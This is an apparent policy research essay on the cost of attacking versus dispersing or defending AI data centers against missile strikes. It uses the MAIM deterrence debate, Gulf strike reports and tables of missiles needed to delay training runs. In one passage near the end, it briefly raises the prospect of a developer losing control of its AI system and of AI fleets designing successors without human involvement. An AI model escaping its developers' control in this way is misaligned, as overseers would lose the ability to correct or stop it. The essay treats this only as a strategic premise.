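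Hoeber's numbers are less convincing than the reasoning. If a defense stopped 90 percent of warheads, Hoeber wrote, the Soviet Union would need eight to ten per target to be highly confident of success, at 15 to 20 times the defender's cost. Ten warheads would give only a 65 percent chance of at least one getting through, and 90 percent confidence would take 22. The cost multiples imply that a warhead costs about twice as much as defending one target, but Hoeber gives no price for either.

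By one preliminary estimate, $3 billion to $5 billion would buy enough short-range defenses for the Minuteman III silos to make the Soviet Union use four warheads on each instead of two. For 550 silos that is 1,100 more warheads, and each one would cost the United States $2.7 million to $4.5 million in defenses. At the American estimates of Soviet prices from the 1970s, the ratio would be roughly 0.3 to 0.6 if the defenses worked.

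Electronics have become cheaper over the past forty years, but it is still unclear whether space-based missile defense is affordable. Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Trump administration's Golden Dome missile shield, told Congress in April 2026 that space-based interceptors might be too expensive even for that program.

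Hoeber's reasoning favors the attacker when the target is a data center. Site overhead is mostly guards, engineers, spare generators and trenches for fiber, none of which gets cheaper the way electronics did, while cruise missiles may be getting much cheaper.

### Costlow's objections, applied to compute sites

Costlow thinks Nitze's test should carry some weight, but that failing it shouldn't be enough to reject a defense. The test assumes that an adversary knows the true ratio, wants to spend money on overcoming the defense, has the money, and doubts that its existing weapons are enough. Costlow finds the last assumption especially doubtful, since senior Russian officials already say their missiles can defeat American defenses.

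The same assumption often fails for data centers. A state with 3,000 suitable missiles to spare could target a hundred compute sites without buying more. The cost of targeting one more site would not affect its decision until the sites outnumbered the missiles it was willing to use.

Costlow also points out that nobody rejects a $13 billion aircraft carrier because a much cheaper weapon could sink it. That is a good argument for owning a large AI campus, which is useful every day that nobody attacks it, but a weak one for splitting the campus up, because the overhead of extra sites buys mainly protection.

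A stronger objection is that a dollar ratio leaves out the value of what a defense protects. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to American cities, Costlow writes, no sensible person would care that they cost more than the warheads. Clark similarly asks in *Golden Dome* what missile defense should be cost-effective compared to, since the alternative is a threat of nuclear retaliation. An owner could choose to spend $24 million on a site that an attacker can cover for $6 million if the work there were important enough. But the more a project matters to its owner, the more a rival may want to stop it, so assuming a higher value raises what both sides would pay.

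### Weapons with other uses

An attacker that fires missiles at data centers has fewer left for the ships and air bases that matter in a wider war, so it may spare a low-priority site that takes many missiles. Dennis Murphy of Georgia Tech, writing in The Conversation (2026), suggests that Iran may have hit the Gulf data centers as "targets of opportunity or convenience", since they were large, fairly fragile and had no air defenses of their own. If so, Iran might have sent its drones elsewhere had the strikes required modestly more weapons.

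That protection lasts only while compute is a low priority for the attacker. If a government believed, as the MAIM proposal assumes, that a rival's AI project threatened its survival, it would strike the chips before almost anything else. A shortage of munitions therefore probably protects ordinary cloud sites better than the training projects that a rival fears most. Attacks on data centers can also use up the defender's weapons. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* lists depleting Gulf air defense stocks among the aims such strikes served.

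### One strike or hundreds

Costlow argues that an adversary needing more than 200 missiles to overcome American defenses must consider whether the United States would mistake them for the start of a nuclear first strike. Dividing compute among many sites could create the same worry without any interceptors, because attacks on a hundred sites across a country would look like general war, while a government might describe destroying one remote campus as a limited act.

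Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, think that being on home territory already protects most American and Chinese data centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data center would probably be worse than a cyberattack. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

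But in the worked calculation, destroying a hundred small sites takes only 2.5 times as many missiles as destroying a single one-gigawatt campus, 300 against 120. Even the attack on the campus might be large enough to be misread. If the first missile to land on American soil would mean war, needing more missiles adds little deterrence. Small sites might even make a first strike easier to consider, because an attacker could destroy one 10 MW building as a warning and stop there.

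There is little evidence on whether striking a nuclear-armed state's AI sites would provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine has struck Moscow with conventional weapons without provoking one, but Russia and Ukraine were already at war because Russia had invaded. No state has bombed the territory of a nuclear-armed rival to stop a technology project.

### Delay as the attacker's aim

Costlow repeats an example from Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, who wrote a classic RAND book on defense economics. Suppose the Allies in World War II had compared their options by the number of enemy ships sunk for a given effort. That would have been the wrong measure, because they only needed to keep the ships from doing their job, and mines might have done that more cheaply. Likewise, an attacker who wants to stop an AI project doesn't need to destroy every chip.

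Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM aims to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. A delay of a few months might matter too. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025, so a six-month delay to the United States would have erased its lead.

Delaying a training run costs an attacker less than destroying all the computing power it uses. If the run has six months left and can continue on whatever chips survive, the attacker must destroy a share D / (6 + D) of the computing power to delay it by D months.

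| Delay the attacker wants | Share of computing power to destroy | Missiles needed against 100 sites of 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | about 80 |
| 6 months | 50% | about 160 |
| 18 months | 75% | about 240 |

The missile counts assume three missiles per site, as in the worked calculation, which together destroy a site about 94 percent of the time. Causing a six-month delay costs the attacker a little over half as much as covering every site.

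A strike can also cause more delay than its physical damage would suggest. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says the Gulf sites suffered moderate damage but extensive disruption. It also describes a March 11 strike on a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah that interrupted salary payments to parts of the Iranian military. Frightening investors is harder, and Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's AI projects and failed.

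The delay from an attack is also temporary. If each attack set a project back six months, a three-year delay would take six attacks, each with the same risk of war. David Abecassis has argued that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough to make it give up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would still slow the rival, and that each escalation would show how far the other side was prepared to go.

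### Replacing chips and missiles

The value ratio counts chips at their purchase price, which assumes that chips are for sale. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues (2025) warn in *Data Centers at Risk* that when those supply chains falter, computing slows and American military command suffers. During a blockade, the ratio would understate the owner's losses, and chips that survived at scattered sites would be worth much more than their purchase price.

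The comparison can also be made in time instead of dollars, by how long each side takes to recover. A 1,000 MW campus takes 1 to 3.6 years to build. At the U.S. Navy's past rate of 86 Tomahawks a year, replacing the 120 missiles fired at the campus would take about 1.4 years, so the two sides would recover in roughly the same time. At the planned capacity of more than 1,000 a year, replacing the missiles would take about six weeks.

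However, Wildeford and Delaney note that a company could move its training to other facilities instead of waiting for new chips. The biggest American owners together have many times the computing power of any one campus, so they could in principle replace a lost one by interrupting other work. Chinese companies have far less to spare. Slow replacement therefore hurts the country with less computing power more, whatever the dollar value of its losses.

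### Unequal budgets

A cost-exchange ratio counts a dollar the same for both sides, even when one has far more to spend. An owner who spends $40 million on a site that an attacker can cover for $6 million has a ratio of nearly 7, but could still add sites faster than an attacker with a tenth of its budget could cover them. That makes dispersal more plausible for American companies facing Iran than for anyone facing China or the United States.

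But a rich owner can't buy chips with the money it spends on protection. At the worked calculation's prices, spreading one gigawatt among 1,000 sites costs $40 billion for hardware and $15 billion to $70 billion for overhead. The same money would buy 1.4 to 2.75 gigawatts on a few large campuses. The owner therefore gives up 27 to 64 percent of its potential computing power before any attack, so a rival who only wanted to slow it down would have partly succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect hardening to draw money away from research.

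### The dispute over MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney treat dispersal mainly as a reason that sabotage might fail. They argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI progress is gradual, so a rival would not know when to act, and its attack might fail because companies can rebuild data centers and increasingly train models across several places. They also mention hardened or underground sites, but present hardening and concealment as one risky option, not a recommendation. They give no costs for any of these measures.

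Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM depends on preemption, so it shouldn't be judged by the conditions for successful retaliation. A state would act when it saw a project as an imminent threat, for example when a huge fleet of AI systems was designing its successors without human involvement. They expect that stage to last months or years, long enough for a rival to respond. They also say that leading AI projects need data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that removing the present vulnerabilities would take so much time and effort that a project would fall behind its competitors. They don't give a cost ratio either.

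Published data on compute support parts of both arguments. Google DeepMind's experiments with low-communication training support Wildeford and Delaney's view that a company can divide a training run among sites, at least for small models. But dividing a run finely enough to make each site a poor target costs more than the hardware is worth, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Their argument is weaker if the run is divided among a few dozen large sites, because training would slow only a little. Spreading the run across that many sites would not protect them from a state with thousands of missiles, but it would make sabotage harder for a state with a few dozen missiles.

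### Proposals after the Gulf strikes

Vogt and Kollars warn that new campuses concentrate enormous value in a few fixed places. They list planned sites of up to 11 gigawatts. At the price used in the worked calculation, a site of that size would hold about $440 billion of buildings and chips. They want defense planners to consider how to protect such sites but do not propose splitting them up. They give figures for the sites' size but not for the cost of attacking or defending them.

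In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026), researchers connected with the Payne Institute, an energy policy center at the Colorado School of Mines, advise governments above all to disperse data centers geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure. The institute's published summary presents this advice as a judgment and gives no costs.

*Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, makes the fullest case for dispersal. It recommends spreading data and computing across countries, being able to shift work when a site fails, and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Herzinger works on defense policy for Microsoft and says openly that the company would benefit. The article says dispersal raises an attacker's costs "exponentially" but gives no figures. In the worked calculation, going from 100 sites to 1,000 raises the number of missiles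 needed tenfold, or about twelvefold if the attacker wants to destroy every site.

Herzinger gives one number, from an American military cloud solicitation that requires providers to keep data centers at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. That is farther apart than the sites Iran hit in Bahrain and the UAE, but a major power's missiles could still reach sites that far apart. Having several separate sites also gives an owner some protection from accidents, a benefit that no attack ratio includes. Fires at South Korean data centers in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services.

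Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) instead considers which work belongs in which country. A company could keep its most important training at home and do other work abroad, which might reduce the risk without adding sites.

### Whether survival steadies a rivalry

Reagan's 1985 directive gives the usual argument for making things hard to destroy. In a crisis, an adversary has a reason to strike first at anything vulnerable, and making it less vulnerable takes that reason away. On this view, a country that kept all its AI capacity at five campuses would give an adversary a reason to attack early, and spreading the capacity out would make both sides calmer.

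Hendrycks and Khoja think the opposite about projects aimed at superintelligence. They argue that neither side can achieve dominance as long as each can see and disrupt the other's work, and that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would lead to panic. They also worry that a developer might lose control of its system, in which case even its allies might want to be able to stop it. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article goes further and suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralized and unhardened.

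The two views fit different kinds of computing. A missile that survives an attack does no harm until someone launches it, and a government that knows its missiles will survive can wait. A training project that survives keeps advancing, which is what a rival who fears the result wants to prevent. Making sites harder to destroy is probably stabilizing when they run banks and hospitals, but it may remove the only outside check on a training project. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this check is so valuable, since rivals could steal an advanced model and would probably still have working nuclear weapons.

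Dispersal could also be dangerous while it was under way. A thousand sites would take years to build, and a rival could watch them going up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that states with weak AI programs might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals. Such states would have reason to attack before the network was finished.

An owner could try to get the benefits of both approaches by dispersing ordinary work and leaving its largest training clusters exposed. But if low-communication training works at large scale, a rival could not rule out that the small sites were training a model together. The chip location checks and AI-assisted data center inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones.
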